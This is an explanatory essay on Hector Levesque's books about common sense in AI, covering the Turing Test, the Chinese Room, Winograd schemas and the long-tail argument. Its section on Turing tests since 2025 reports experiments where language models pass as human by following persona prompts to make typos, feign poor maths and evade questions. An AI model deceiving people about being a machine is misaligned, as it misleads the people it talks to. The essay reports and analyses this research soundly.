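# Hector Levesque's books on common sense and the Turing Test

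## The two books and the difference between real and faked intelligence

Hector Levesque, born in 1951, is a Canadian computer scientist and professor emeritus at the University of Toronto. He works on knowledge representation, the part of artificial intelligence (AI) concerned with writing down knowledge in a form that programs can reason with. He has written two books on AI for readers outside the field, both published by MIT Press. The first is the 172-page *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017). He wrote the second, *Machines Like Us* (2022), with Ronald Brachman, who held senior posts at Bell Labs, Yahoo and the US defence research agency DARPA before moving to Cornell Tech in New York. The two had already written a standard textbook, *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2004).

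In the 2017 book, Levesque argues that a machine can behave intelligently for a while without being intelligent, and that learning patterns from data accounts for only some of what people do. The rest, which he calls common sense, depends on using knowledge. The 2022 book, *Machines like Us*, is more about how to build a machine with common sense. Brachman and Levesque imagine a self-driving car that drives better than its owner but just sits at a traffic light stuck on red. They ask what the car lacks, how one might add it, and why nobody should let such a machine act on its own without it.

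### Symbolic AI and statistical learning

Levesque's programme goes back to John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, and his 1958 paper "Programs with Common Sense". McCarthy wanted a program that holds facts as sentences in formal logic and deduces from them what to do. In *Back To The Real AI*, a review of the 2017 book, Marshall quotes McCarthy's definition, which says that a program has common sense if it works out for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows. Suppose the program knows that a soy latte needs soy milk, and the barista tells it that the soy milk has run out. It should conclude on its own that it should order something else.

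This approach is symbolic AI, or "good old-fashioned AI" (GOFAI). Its programs keep a knowledge base, a store of symbolic statements that they treat as true, and apply rules of reasoning to it. Statistical learning uses examples instead of hand-written facts. The builder supplies many of them, such as photographs with and without cats, and a procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers fit. Levesque calls the modern form adaptive machine learning. Statistical learning also includes large language models, which are neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next.

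Kautz, who reviewed the 2022 book, says symbolic AI dominated the field until 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a contest in recognising objects in images. Levesque dates the change earlier, to around 1990. The dates differ because Kautz is tracking the technique researchers used, while Levesque is tracking the goal they pursued. In Levesque's account, researchers had dropped McCarthy's problem for easier ones well before neural networks took over.

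By 2017 statistical learning was clearly the more successful engineering approach, and Levesque did not dispute it. His case therefore depends on separating two questions about an ability X. The scientific question is how anything physical could do X, and the technological question is whether we can build something roughly X-like. A product that is right nearly all the time may answer the technological question very well without answering the scientific one, since it may get its results by means that have little to do with X. An engineer can often tolerate a rare mistake, but a scientist has to ask whether it means the whole mechanism is the wrong one.

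One philosopher who reviewed the 2017 book was not convinced that the move to statistical learning was a mistake, since sciences change their questions all the time. Modern logic itself grew up when scholars set aside older questions about the foundations of knowledge and turned to proof within formal systems, and symbolic AI descends from that change. The reviewer also wondered whether Levesque was defending his life's work. Levesque agrees that the move is something like a change of subject, but he replies that the old subject still needs explaining. People act on things they know, including things they have only read about, and he thinks a knowledge-based account is the only candidate for explaining how. As Marshall reads him, Levesque doesn't object to the newer research and regrets only that it replaced the older kind instead of running beside it.

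That is a good answer to anyone who thinks symbolic AI lost the argument. It is less effective against the possibility that a system built by statistical learning might come to use knowledge, which seemed less likely in 2017 than it does now.

### The complaint against the Turing Test

We need a test to tell whether a machine has an ability or only something that resembles it. The best-known is Alan Turing's, from 1950, which counts a machine as thinking if a questioner cannot tell it from a person in typed conversation. Turing started from a parlour game in which a man pretends to be a woman, and asked whether questioners would go wrong as often with a machine in the man's place. Fooling 30% of questioners in five minutes was Turing's prediction for about the year 2000, as *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out, though people often quote it as the test's pass mark.

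Levesque objects that Turing's game is about deception. A machine that understood every question perfectly would still have to invent a childhood and a body to win. *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) distinguishes two things a machine might do to a questioner who writes in Chinese: fool her into thinking she is dealing with a Chinese-speaking person, or convince her that it understands her Chinese. Turing's game requires the first, and Levesque thought this contrast showed most clearly what is wrong with the game. The free-form conversation makes the problem worse, because a player in difficulty can crack a joke or change the subject.

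One precedent was ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, which picked out keywords and turned the user's remarks back as questions, as a psychotherapist might. Some users still asked for time alone with it, according to Communications of the ACM. The Loebner competition, a restricted Turing Test for chatbots, began in 1991, and its first winner misled the judges partly by imitating typing errors, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). Levesque's own example is a participant who types only "I love the Yankees!" and so passes for a fanatical baseball fan.

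Levesque still accepted behaviour as evidence of intelligence. He concluded in 2009 that Turing was right on the main point, but that the test should ask for different behaviour. His replacement test uses Winograd schemas, which are questions about what a pronoun refers to, and a program can't pass it through charm or evasion.

### The Chinese Room and the addition book

The philosopher John Searle thought we should not trust behaviour at all, since it can mislead. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines sitting in a room with a large book of instructions. People outside pass in messages in Chinese, which he cannot read. He follows the instructions, copies out some characters and hands them back, and the people outside take him for a native speaker. A common reply is that Searle and the book together understand Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorised the book and threw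 it away, there would be only him, and he would still know no Chinese.

Levesque answers that the argument depends on what the book contains. A long English manual of Chinese grammar and vocabulary would also let the man reply, and anyone who memorised it would have learned Chinese. Searle needs a book that lets the man reply without teaching him Chinese, and Levesque claims that no such book can exist. Nobody knows what a book for Chinese conversation would contain, so he argues the point for a more familiar task, adding twenty ten-digit numbers.

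The first book lists all the answers. It has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number, each chapter has ten billion sections for the second number, and so on for all twenty numbers. The man turns to the right place and copies out the sum, so he is obviously not adding. But the book needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰ (the usual estimate is nearer 10⁸⁰, which strengthens his argument). Marshall misprints the number of entries as "10×200" and calls it twice the number of atoms. By Levesque's figure, every atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ entries. A partial list would not work either. With 10²⁰ entries, roughly the most that Levesque thought anyone could store in 2009, the chance of finding a randomly chosen list of numbers is one in 10¹⁸⁰.

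A second book is short enough to be a pamphlet. It has a ten-by-ten table with the sum of every pair of single digits, and a procedure for using the table to add one digit to a running total. The man uses this procedure to work down the rightmost column. If the column adds up to 93, he writes 3 and carries 9 into the next column to the left. He continues until he runs out of columns. Nothing in the pamphlet has to identify the marks as numbers. Still, anyone who memorises it can add, since this is more or less the method that schools teach.

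Levesque also considers a cleverer possible fake in between, a device that stores the sums of all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers. In his view, someone who used it twenty times, keeping track of the carries, would be adding, only in base ten billion instead of base ten. Someone who used it once to report the sum of two numbers would be looking up an answer. So using a large table does not by itself make the adding fake. Levesque cares whether the person breaks the problem into parts and combines them by a method that would also work for longer lists.

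The argument does rule out the magic book. It is easy to say that such a book is possible in principle, but Searle needs to explain what his instructions contain. Levesque asks why we should suppose that an unlimited conversation in Chinese is easier to fake if nobody can fake a twelve-digit answer to a single page of numbers.

Conversation might be easier to fake than addition, because each list of numbers has one right sum, whereas conversation tolerates many replies, including vague ones. A shortcut that fails at addition can therefore still work in conversation. Levesque guards against this by requiring conversation that is natural, cooperative, unrestricted and as long as necessary, which is much more than any actual Turing Test has involved. We also know what adding is, so we can inspect an odd procedure and agree that it qualifies. There is no such agreement about understanding Chinese,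 and Levesque admits that "we can only wave our hands" about Searle's actual book.

Searle's argument also has a premise that the arithmetic example does not address. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives it as the claim that syntax, the handling of symbols by their form, does not suffice for semantics, their meaning. Levesque himself allows that the man with the pamphlet may add without knowing that he is dealing with numbers. Searle could accept that and reply that the man in his room likewise converses without knowing that a certain character means "dog". Levesque sets the philosophy aside and asks what mechanism could produce the behaviour. That is a sensible policy for an AI researcher, but it does not answer this part of Searle's case.

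### Language models in the Turing Test since 2025

In January 2025, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* that all but one of their participants identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine in a test that closely followed Turing's instructions. Two months later, Jones and Bergen (2025) reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that newer models had passed. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a longer test.

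Their interrogators chatted by text with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to pick the human. The 284 participants, who were psychology students at UC San Diego and paid workers from the online platform Prolific, played 1,023 games. Some models were given some background and told only that they were in a Turing Test and should convince the interrogator they were human. Others were also told to act like a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA was included to check that the interrogators were paying attention. If interrogators couldn't tell the person from the machine, they would pick each half the time.

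| Games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human | Students, 5 min | Online workers, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Online workers, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
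| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

So the models passed, and interrogators even chose GPT-4.5 over the real person. The lower rows are a problem for the test. GPT-4o did no better than a keyword program from the 1960s, although it is far more capable at nearly any intellectual task. GPT-4.5 doubled its score when the researchers gave it a character to play, which did not change what it could work out. The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* lists some of the instructions, which included making typos, being bad at maths and knowing little. The 1991 Loebner winner had also made typos.

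The interrogators mostly did not test intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Some chose ELIZA as the human because it was rude, which they did not expect of an AI. Jones and Bergen make remarks close to Levesque's own view in UC San Diego's account of the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models", and Bergen says that it increasingly measures humanlikeness.

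Jones and Bergen dispute that the models succeeded through simple tricks alone. Each game sets the machine against a real person, so to win half of them it must seem more human than half of its opponents, and a few typos will not achieve that. Their argument has some force, since ELIZA's methods lost badly and keeping up a character for fifteen minutes takes real command of language. But the machine has to match the interrogator's idea of a human being, and it can do that without showing much understanding of anything else.

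A Finnish experiment from May 2026 offers similar evidence. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected GPT-5.2 to fail in Finnish, a language with far less training text. They set no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes but averaged only about five questions each. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided, though the sample was small and the model had the advantage of knowing the length of the human's answer. The researchers also had the model write its own role prompt. The prompt gave the aim as "not to appear intelligent or helpful" but to pass for an ordinary person, and it allowed forgetfulness, evasive answers and light humour. Bergen had suggested that models can act human without being able to work out what that requires. This newer model worked it out when asked, and its answer nearly matched Levesque's list of complaints.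 The judges' assumptions also helped the model. In 23 exchanges they cited colloquial Finnish as the mark of a human, and they were right in 2.

A machine can pass a Turing test because people miss evidence that is in the text. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) reexamined 557 pairs of transcripts from the Jones and Bergen study. The original interrogators had been right in 55% of them. From the same text, Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI writing, in 89%. The judging models are newer than the models they judged and may have been trained on similar output. *Beyond pass or fail*, by Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), found something similar for single written answers to short stories about deception and irony. More than 3,800 people could still tell human answers from GPT-5's, though less well than from GPT-4's, and GPT-5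 was much more accurate as a judge than they were. A simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typos sorted the GPT-5 pairs correctly about 93% of the time.

Machines' success at the Turing Test also has limits. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a test with spoken conversation in which human judges were correct about 73% of the time. Wellyanto and colleagues had a system imitate one person to that person's friends and coworkers, who picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. With so few rounds, that result can't be distinguished from guessing.

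Levesque was right about the test itself, and GPT-4o's tie with ELIZA is probably the best single piece of evidence for that. That does not settle whether the models that passed are the mindless fakes he had in mind, and his addition argument partly supports the view that they are not. LLaMa-3.1-405B runs on about 405 billion stored numbers, a few billionths of the 10²⁰ entries that Levesque took as the limit of storage, while a conversation of several messages can go in far more ways than any table could list. The model therefore cannot look up whole replies and has to take the messages apart and put an answer together, as the man with the pamphlet does. But ELIZA was not a lookup table either, so ruling out the table does not tell us how much the model understands.

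## Winograd schemas as a test of understanding

Levesque proposed his replacement for the Turing Test in 2010 and developed it with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who also work on common-sense reasoning. The test consists of short questions with two possible answers. A person who reads that "the trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" takes "it" to be the trophy, usually without noticing that the word is ambiguous. If "big" is replaced with "small", "it" is the suitcase. The two sentences together form a Winograd schema, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example.

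### How a schema works

A schema has four features, according to Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012), in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*:

1. The sentence mentions two parties of the same kind, such as two men, two women, two objects or two groups.
2. A pronoun refers to one of them but would suit the other just as well grammatically.
3. The question asks which party the pronoun refers to.
4. Replacing one word (the special word) with another (the alternate word) leaves a sensible sentence but reverses the answer.

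The examiner gives the machine only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always chooses the party mentioned first will be right about "big" and wrong about "small", so it will score about 50% over many schemas. The same is true of a program that chooses the nearest noun, or follows any other rule that ignores the special word, because the two sentences are otherwise identical.

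A program might still find the answer from the special word alone, which is the first of two pitfalls in writing schemas. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" has an alternate version ending in "carcinogenic". Only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so a program can match the words and ignore the rest of the sentence. A subtler case is "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", with "slow" as the alternate word. Either vehicle could be going fast, but racecars and speed appear together so often in text that a program can guess the answer from that association. Levesque and colleagues replaced the racecar with a delivery truck.

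The other pitfall is a question whose answer is not obvious enough to an untrained reader ("your Aunt Edna, say"). In "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner", Bill clearly won. The schema also needs a twin sentence in which Frank clearly won, but replacing "jealous" with "pleased" doesn't work, because Frank could be pleased for Bill. In the repaired version, Bill is Frank's longtime rival, and Frank feels either "vindicated" or "crushed" when Bill reveals the result.

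Schemas should also be "Google-proof", meaning that access to a huge collection of text should not help much. In one schema, Joan thanks Susan for all the help she had "given" or "received". Those two words appear in much the same contexts, so counting which words occur near them should not reveal whether "she" is Joan or Susan. The 2012 paper added the condition that nobody had yet posted the answers on the web.

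Since a program that guesses gets half the questions right, Levesque proposed a penalty for wrong answers in his 2013 lecture *On Our Best Behaviour*:

score = max(0, N − k·Wrong) / N

Here N is the number of questions, Wrong is the number of wrong answers and k sets the size of the penalty. With N = 25 and k = 5, one mistake gives a score of (25 − 5)/25 = 0.8, and five or more give 0. A system that is right 90% of the time averages 2.5 mistakes and a score of about 0.5. A guesser would score above zero in about one test in 2,200.

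### From right answers to thinking

The case for the test has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People answer these questions by using background knowledge that the sentence does not state.
2. The design leaves no cheap statistical cue that would give the answer without such knowledge.
3. So a system that answers about as well as people do is doing what we call thinking in people.

Winograd's original example supports the first premise: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Replacing "feared" with "advocated" changes the referent of "they" from the councilmen to the demonstrators. To work out who "they" are, a reader has to know something about why councils refuse permits. Levesque and colleagues wrote of how people do this that "using what we know is the only explanation that makes sense."

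They considered two conclusions about anything that answers correctly. The stronger one is that it is very probably thinking in the full sense. They settled for the weaker one, that it is behaving in a way we would say shows thinking in people, which let them avoid a philosophical dispute, as Turing had. But the weaker claim is so safe that it implies almost nothing about how the machine works, which was the scientific question Levesque cared about. To conclude that a machine uses knowledge, we have to assume that it gets its answers in roughly the way people do.

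The 2012 paper also expressed mixed views on statistical methods. It expected a knowledge-based system to win, but if statistical methods worked better, "so be it". It also said that a system using statistics alone, with no world knowledge and nothing that simulates reasoning, would not conform to "the spirit of the test". A test with two possible answers can't detect whether a system works this way, so someone would have to examine the system's workings or try it on other tasks.

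### The 2016 contest and the breakthrough in 2019

The software company Nuance Communications offered $25,000 for a program that could pass the Winograd Schema Challenge. *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz, described a contest in two rounds with a threshold of about 90%. Schemas are slow to write (Davis wrote about three an hour), so the organisers kept them for the final. The qualifying round used ordinary pronoun problems, mostly from published books. In one, a donkey wishes that a wart on its leg would disappear, "and it did", and the program has to work out what "it" refers to.

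The contest took place in July 2016. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that four teams entered six systems, which faced 60 problems. The best systems got 29 right, or 48%. Unexpected punctuation in the input file had caused errors in one team's programs, and with a corrected file its best score was 58%. Some problems had more than two possible answers, and guessing would have scored 44% on the larger pool from which the organisers drew. Nobody qualified for the final, so no machine was tested on Winograd schemas in the only Winograd Schema Challenge contest ever held. Nuance later withdrew, and the organisers announced on their website, Commonsense Reasoning, that the prize was no longer on offer.

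A neural network achieved the 58% score. According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), most of the other teams used Levesque's preferred symbolic approach but gave their programs only the knowledge that the published examples needed. Symbolic AI did poorly, but mostly because those programs had so little knowledge to work with.

People do well on these questions, but not perfectly. David Bender tested 403 online workers in 2015, and they answered 92.1% of the questions correctly. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) reports similar results for 21 participants, who averaged 91% on the pronoun problems and 92% and 93% on two sets of schema sentences. Some of the errors were the question writers' fault. On three of the 178 schema sentences, fewer than half of the participants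 chose the intended answer. With Levesque's penalty, even a person who is right 92% of the time would average only about 0.6.

Machines caught up quickly. In May 2019 a system by Kocijan and others reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, and in November another group reached 90.1%. Both groups trained a language model further on similar pronoun problems, without writing down any facts about trophies or town councils.

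The second group also built a larger and harder set called WinoGrande, with about 44,000 fill-in-the-blank items. Online workers wrote the items, and an algorithm filtered out those that a machine could answer from superficial cues. The group's best model scored 79.1%, compared with 94% for people. OpenAI's GPT-4 later scored 87.5% with a few examples in its prompt.

### Memorised and reworded sentences

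The proviso about posting answers on the web turned out to matter, because Davis had published more than a hundred schemas on his website. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) report in *WinoWhat* that RedPajama, a public collection of training text for language models, contains 58.2% of the Winograd items. A model that has stored a sentence with its answer can look up the answer, like the man with Levesque's book of sums.

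Gevers and colleagues tested whether the models could handle new wording by rewriting each WinoGrande sentence so that the blank came at the end. For example, the trophy sentence might become "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase, and the thing that is too big is the ___". They did the same with 100 of the original Winograd items and 100 items from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers are not public. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the larger models. Guessing would give about 50%.

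| Model | WinoGrande, public items | Reworded | WinoGrande, private answers | Reworded | Winograd items | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 70B | 78 | 70 | 79 | 70 | 88 | 66 |
| LLaMA 1 65B | 77 | 67 | 79 | 69 | 91 | 68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74 | 68 | 73 | 64 | 86 | 58 |
| OPT 66B | 69 | 58 | 71 | 52 | 82 | 58 |

These models lost 22 to 28 points on the Winograd items and 6 to 19 on WinoGrande. We would expect a larger loss on the Winograd items, which are older and more widely copied, if the models had memorised some of them. Memorisation does not explain the loss on WinoGrande, because only 22 of its public items appear in RedPajama, and the LLaMA 1 models, which were trained on that collection, did not do significantly better on those 22 than on the rest.

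A difference in scoring may explain part of the drop. For the original sentences, the researchers put each candidate in the blank and checked which one led the model to give the words after it a higher probability. In the reworded sentences nothing follows the blank, so they compared the probabilities of the candidates themselves. Gevers and colleagues consider this the better measure of whether a model has found the right referent, but it may also favour whichever candidate is the more common word. The models were also not new, and none worked through the problem in writing before answering.

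Cleaner evidence comes from an earlier generation of models. In *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations* (2020), Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues tested both people and models on Winograd sentences with small changes, such as a synonym in place of a word or a different gender for the people described. The changes had little effect on the human participants but a larger effect on the models, so the new wording had not simply made the questions harder.

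Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tested the leading models of January 2025 on 200 Winograd questions, discarded five that were badly written, and examined the remaining errors. In one question, someone who can't find a spoon stirs their coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. Pens and ink go together in text, so the association points to the wrong answer here, the reverse of the racecar problem.

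Still, one question out of 195 is weak evidence of a model's overall accuracy. Vendrow and colleagues were concerned with reliability. They count the Winograd set among the "saturated" benchmarks, which developers seldom use any more because scores have levelled off near the top and people attribute the remaining errors to bad questions. In this case, the models answered a sound question incorrectly.

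### What the scores say about understanding

In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without solving the problem of understanding. The researcher Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%.

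Hofstadter was right that programs would beat the challenge without settling the larger question, but less right about how they would do it. He expected engineers to find tricks for "this very narrow type" of problem. The decisive advance was a general method of learning from text, which also worked for translation, programming and much else.

The premise that no simple cue was available was partly false. Trichelair and colleagues found in 2018 that 37 of the 273 standard sentences, or 13.6%, can be solved by simple word association. In one of them, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, a word associated with roofs more than with trees. But these sentences can't account for much of the success, because a system that got all 37 right and guessed the other 236 would score about 57%, far below 90%.

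In 2021, Elazar and colleagues attributed the apparent progress on Winograd schemas to lax evaluation, remaining flaws in the datasets, and knowledge and reasoning that leaked in from large amounts of training data. Lax evaluation includes giving a system credit for one sentence of a pair when it gets the other wrong. When the researchers corrected for these problems, the scores of the language models they tested fell considerably.

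If a model has seen the test question, its answer is not evidence of understanding. But "leakage", the third explanation, is an odd word for a case where the model has read many sentences about things that don't fit into other things and can now answer a new question about a trophy. People also bring knowledge to the test from elsewhere, as the first premise requires.

Davis and Morgenstern, Levesque's co-authors in 2012, wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* with Kocijan and others, but without Levesque. They conclude that the test was natural for people and easy to mark but was not an adequate test of common sense. They call it a mistake to have assumed that a machine needs common-sense knowledge to work out what a pronoun refers to, just because people seem to use it. The published schemas also cover only a small part of common sense. They hardly touch on what one person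 believes about another's beliefs, or on crafts such as knitting.

This is a fair criticism of the inference from people to machines, but it does not show that the machines lacked the knowledge. To show that, Kocijan and colleagues rely mainly on failures outside the test, such as nonsensical answers from language models and robots with little grasp of their surroundings. Those examples date from 2022 or earlier, and the models have improved greatly since.

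Davis had once supported the opposite reading. In *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Davis, 2015), he considered two ways a program might pass without deserving to. It might exploit the stylistic habits of the schemas' writers, or there might be so few possible schemas that someone could program each type by hand. He thought neither was likely to work. If purely statistical methods could handle hard pronoun problems in general, he wrote, he would be ready to believe that "they suffice for intelligence generally".

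By 2022 statistical methods had come close to human scores on those problems, and Davis concluded instead that the problems needed less intelligence than he had thought. He had an earlier reason for this conclusion, although it looks like moving the goalposts. In 2015 he had noted that schemas test only shallow spatial knowledge, such as big and small or high and low, and that he had never managed to write one that depended on a sophisticated understanding of shape.

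Kocijan and colleagues suggest that a system with the relevant knowledge could use it in different tasks. The fact that an object too big for one container won't fit into a smaller one applies whether someone is reading about a trophy, following a video or planning how to load a van. They worried that a model trained on pronoun problems might "know" this only when resolving pronouns. That was a reasonable worry about the systems of 2019, but it applies much less to GPT-4, a general-purpose model that got most of WinoGrande right after a few examples. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4 had learned at least some of the relevant knowledge from text, although the pen and coffee examples suggest that newer models did not always use such knowledge when a familiar association favoured the wrong answer.

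A better test would probably have to give up the easy marking that made schemas attractive. Kocijan and colleagues propose open questions about long documents, or new tasks to carry out from spoken or written instructions. Others had suggested asking the machine to explain its answers. Davis rejected that idea in 2015, partly because people are bad at explaining theirs. He thought most people would justify moving a sack of potatoes before the bag of flour underneath it by saying that it wouldn't make sense the other way round. He also thought a machine could probably fake that explanation more easily than it could get the answer right.

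## The argument that learning from data does not give common sense

The systems that matched people on Winograd schemas had learned from text, and nobody had written down facts for them. Levesque's 2017 book contains an argument that learning of this kind cannot give a machine common sense, however well the machine does on a particular test. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A trained system gets its skill from the cases in its training data, which are only a sample of what can happen.
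2. The world has a long tail, meaning that many kinds of event are each very rare but together make a large difference.
3. Some of these rare events matter too much to get wrong.
4. People deal with them by using background knowledge, without having trained on similar cases.
5. So a machine that can deal with them needs a different mechanism.

In an excerpt in the magazine Nautilus, Levesque directs the argument against what he calls the engineering strategy, in which a builder gets the most common cases working and then adds rarer ones until the system handles perhaps 99.9% of cases. Levesque agrees that this works for bridges and rockets. Children learn to walk similarly, on hard floors first and on sand and ice later. He thinks the strategy fails when there is a long tail of rare cases, because the remaining 0.1% may contain much of what matters.

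### A trillion numbers

Levesque's example is a collection of a trillion numbers, nearly all of them small. A thousand of them are around 100 trillion each, which brings the average to about 100,000. Someone who knows none of this tries to estimate the average by drawing numbers at random.

The first ten numbers are 2, 1, 1, 54, 2, 1, 3, 1, 934 and 1, which add up to 1,000, so the sample average is 100. It stays near 100 until, after a thousand draws, the number 1 million raises it to about 1,000. More numbers of that size follow, roughly one in every thousand, and the average holds steady. After a million draws comes 10 billion, and the average rises to about 10,000. It is still there after a billion draws, when most people would think the sample was large enough. The next number is 100 trillion, which raises the average to about 100,000.

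| Size of number | How common | What it adds to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nearly all | About 100 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 billion | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 |
| 100 trillion | 1 in 1 billion | 100,000 |

The large numbers become a thousand times rarer at each step but ten thousand times bigger, so each size adds ten times as much to the total as the one before. The total is about 111,000, which Levesque rounds. A billion draws have a 37% chance of missing all one thousand of the largest numbers, even though these make up nine-tenths of the total.

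Levesque then supposes that each number is the yearly death toll from a new technology in one run of a simulation. The technology would replace a problem that kills 36,000 people a year, about as many as died on American roads in 2012. After a billion runs, the expected toll is 10,000, and the technology looks well worth having. One more run raises the expected toll to 100,000. Levesque concedes that nobody can live by considering only the worst possibilities, but sampling does not show which of them are safe to ignore.

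The arithmetic is right, but even a person with plenty of common sense would get the average wrong, because nothing in the first billion numbers suggests that the collection contains 100 trillion. Levesque knows the answer only because he made up the collection. Coping with a rare event when it comes also differs from estimating how bad the tail is. A driver may manage very well in a snowstorm without knowing how many people die in snowstorms.

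The example also depends on a learner that cannot go beyond its samples. A sample average only adds up what has already appeared, whereas a neural network fits a pattern that also gives answers for new cases. Those answers will be good if the new cases resemble the old ones in ways the network has picked up. Levesque's huge numbers resemble nothing in the sample, but most rare events consist of familiar things in an unfamiliar combination. His own pamphlet on addition shows how much this helps, since its short procedure works for lists that nobody has seen. The argument works only if training cannot produce something like the pamphlet, and the example of the trillion numbers gives no reason to think it cannot.

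### White-outs and XYZZY

Levesque has better examples of how people use background knowledge. One from the book, described by Marshall, is driving in a white-out, when snow hides everything outside the car. Usual driving habits are now dangerous, so the driver has to rely on things he or she knows, such as that it's better to slow down, or a news story about someone caught in the same conditions. Levesque concludes that "a completely new mechanism appears to be at work", and that more practice at ordinary driving would not have produced it.

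His 2013 lecture has a neater example, which starts from a Winograd schema. A large ball crashes through a table because "it" was made of styrofoam, and the question is whether "it" refers to the ball or the table. Levesque replaces "styrofoam" with the invented word "XYZZY". A person can then only guess, and a program that counts which words occur together has nothing to count. Then he supplies some facts about XYZZY. It is a trademarked product of a chemical company and was discovered by a Swedish inventor. It is usually white, though it also comes in green and blue, and it is 98% air, which makes it light and buoyant.

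People stop guessing when they learn that XYZZY is mostly air, and the other facts make no difference. They don't need examples of XYZZY tables collapsing. Levesque infers that people answer the original question correctly because they already know something similar about styrofoam, and that they would behave differently without this knowledge.

This example is good evidence that a single belief can control what people do, but weaker evidence about where the rest of their knowledge comes from. The fact about air helps only someone who also knows that materials full of air tend to be weak, and that a weak table gives way under a heavy ball. People might well have learned those things from many examples. A language model can also be given the fact about XYZZY in its prompt, with no further training, so the example does not distinguish between machines that learn from data and machines that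 can be told things.

### Learning from experience and learning from language

Levesque holds that people learn most of what they know through language rather than from experience. Marshall's review gives some of his examples. People learn the word "hunger" by being hungry, but they learn "incarnate" from other words. They see that lemons are yellow, but they read that bears hibernate. They learn to ride a bicycle by trial and error, but they read a manual to learn how to look after a canary, because trial and error would be cruel to the bird.

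In 2017 this contrast seemed to match the two kinds of AI. Statistical systems learned from something like experience, such as photographs of cats, and only a system with a knowledge base could learn by being told. Language models fit neither side, because they learn statistically, as a cat recogniser does, but from the books and manuals that people learn from.

This matters for the long-tail argument because it changes what is in the sample. Few drivers have been in a white-out, and a recording of ordinary driving would hardly ever include one. But people write reports and advice about white-outs far more than they write about uneventful drives, because white-outs are rare and dangerous. Levesque's driver remembers a news story, and a language model may have trained on the same story. Text covers much more of the long tail than one person's experience could, though not all of it.

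In the 2013 lecture, Levesque doubted that a small program put on the web could acquire what it needed by itself. Understanding language already takes knowledge, a difficulty Marshall calls a threatened infinite regress, so people would have to spoon-feed a machine much of what they know. Language models avoided this problem. Their training starts from random numbers, and their grasp of grammar, word meanings and facts about the world improves together, so none has to come first. The resulting models are not small, and developers usually train them further to follow instructions, but Levesque's doubt about acquiring the information looks mistaken.

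The computer scientist Yejin Choi (2022), in *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, agreed with Levesque that AI lacked common sense but blamed logic for much of the earlier failure. Everyday conclusions are usually guesses that new information can overturn. Choi's example is a drawing of one monster running behind another in a tunnel. We assume the chase is hostile, but would change our minds if we heard that the monsters were practising a dance. A logical system also needs people to supply its concepts and rules in advance, and the hand-written collections had always been too narrow. Choi wanted machines to reason in ordinary language, which people already use to express what they know. COMET, a system from Choi's group, learned from a large collection of everyday facts written as plain descriptions. People still had to compile those facts, so later language models support Choi's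 view better than COMET did.

Gault (2026), in *These Tech Workers Made ChatGPT Drive a Toyota Corolla*, reports that a team had general-purpose language models steer a real car round a simple parking-lot course. This is much easier than driving in a white-out. But the models had no driving data to train on, so "skill comes from sampled cases" has to cover much more than it did when Levesque wrote.

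### The car wash question

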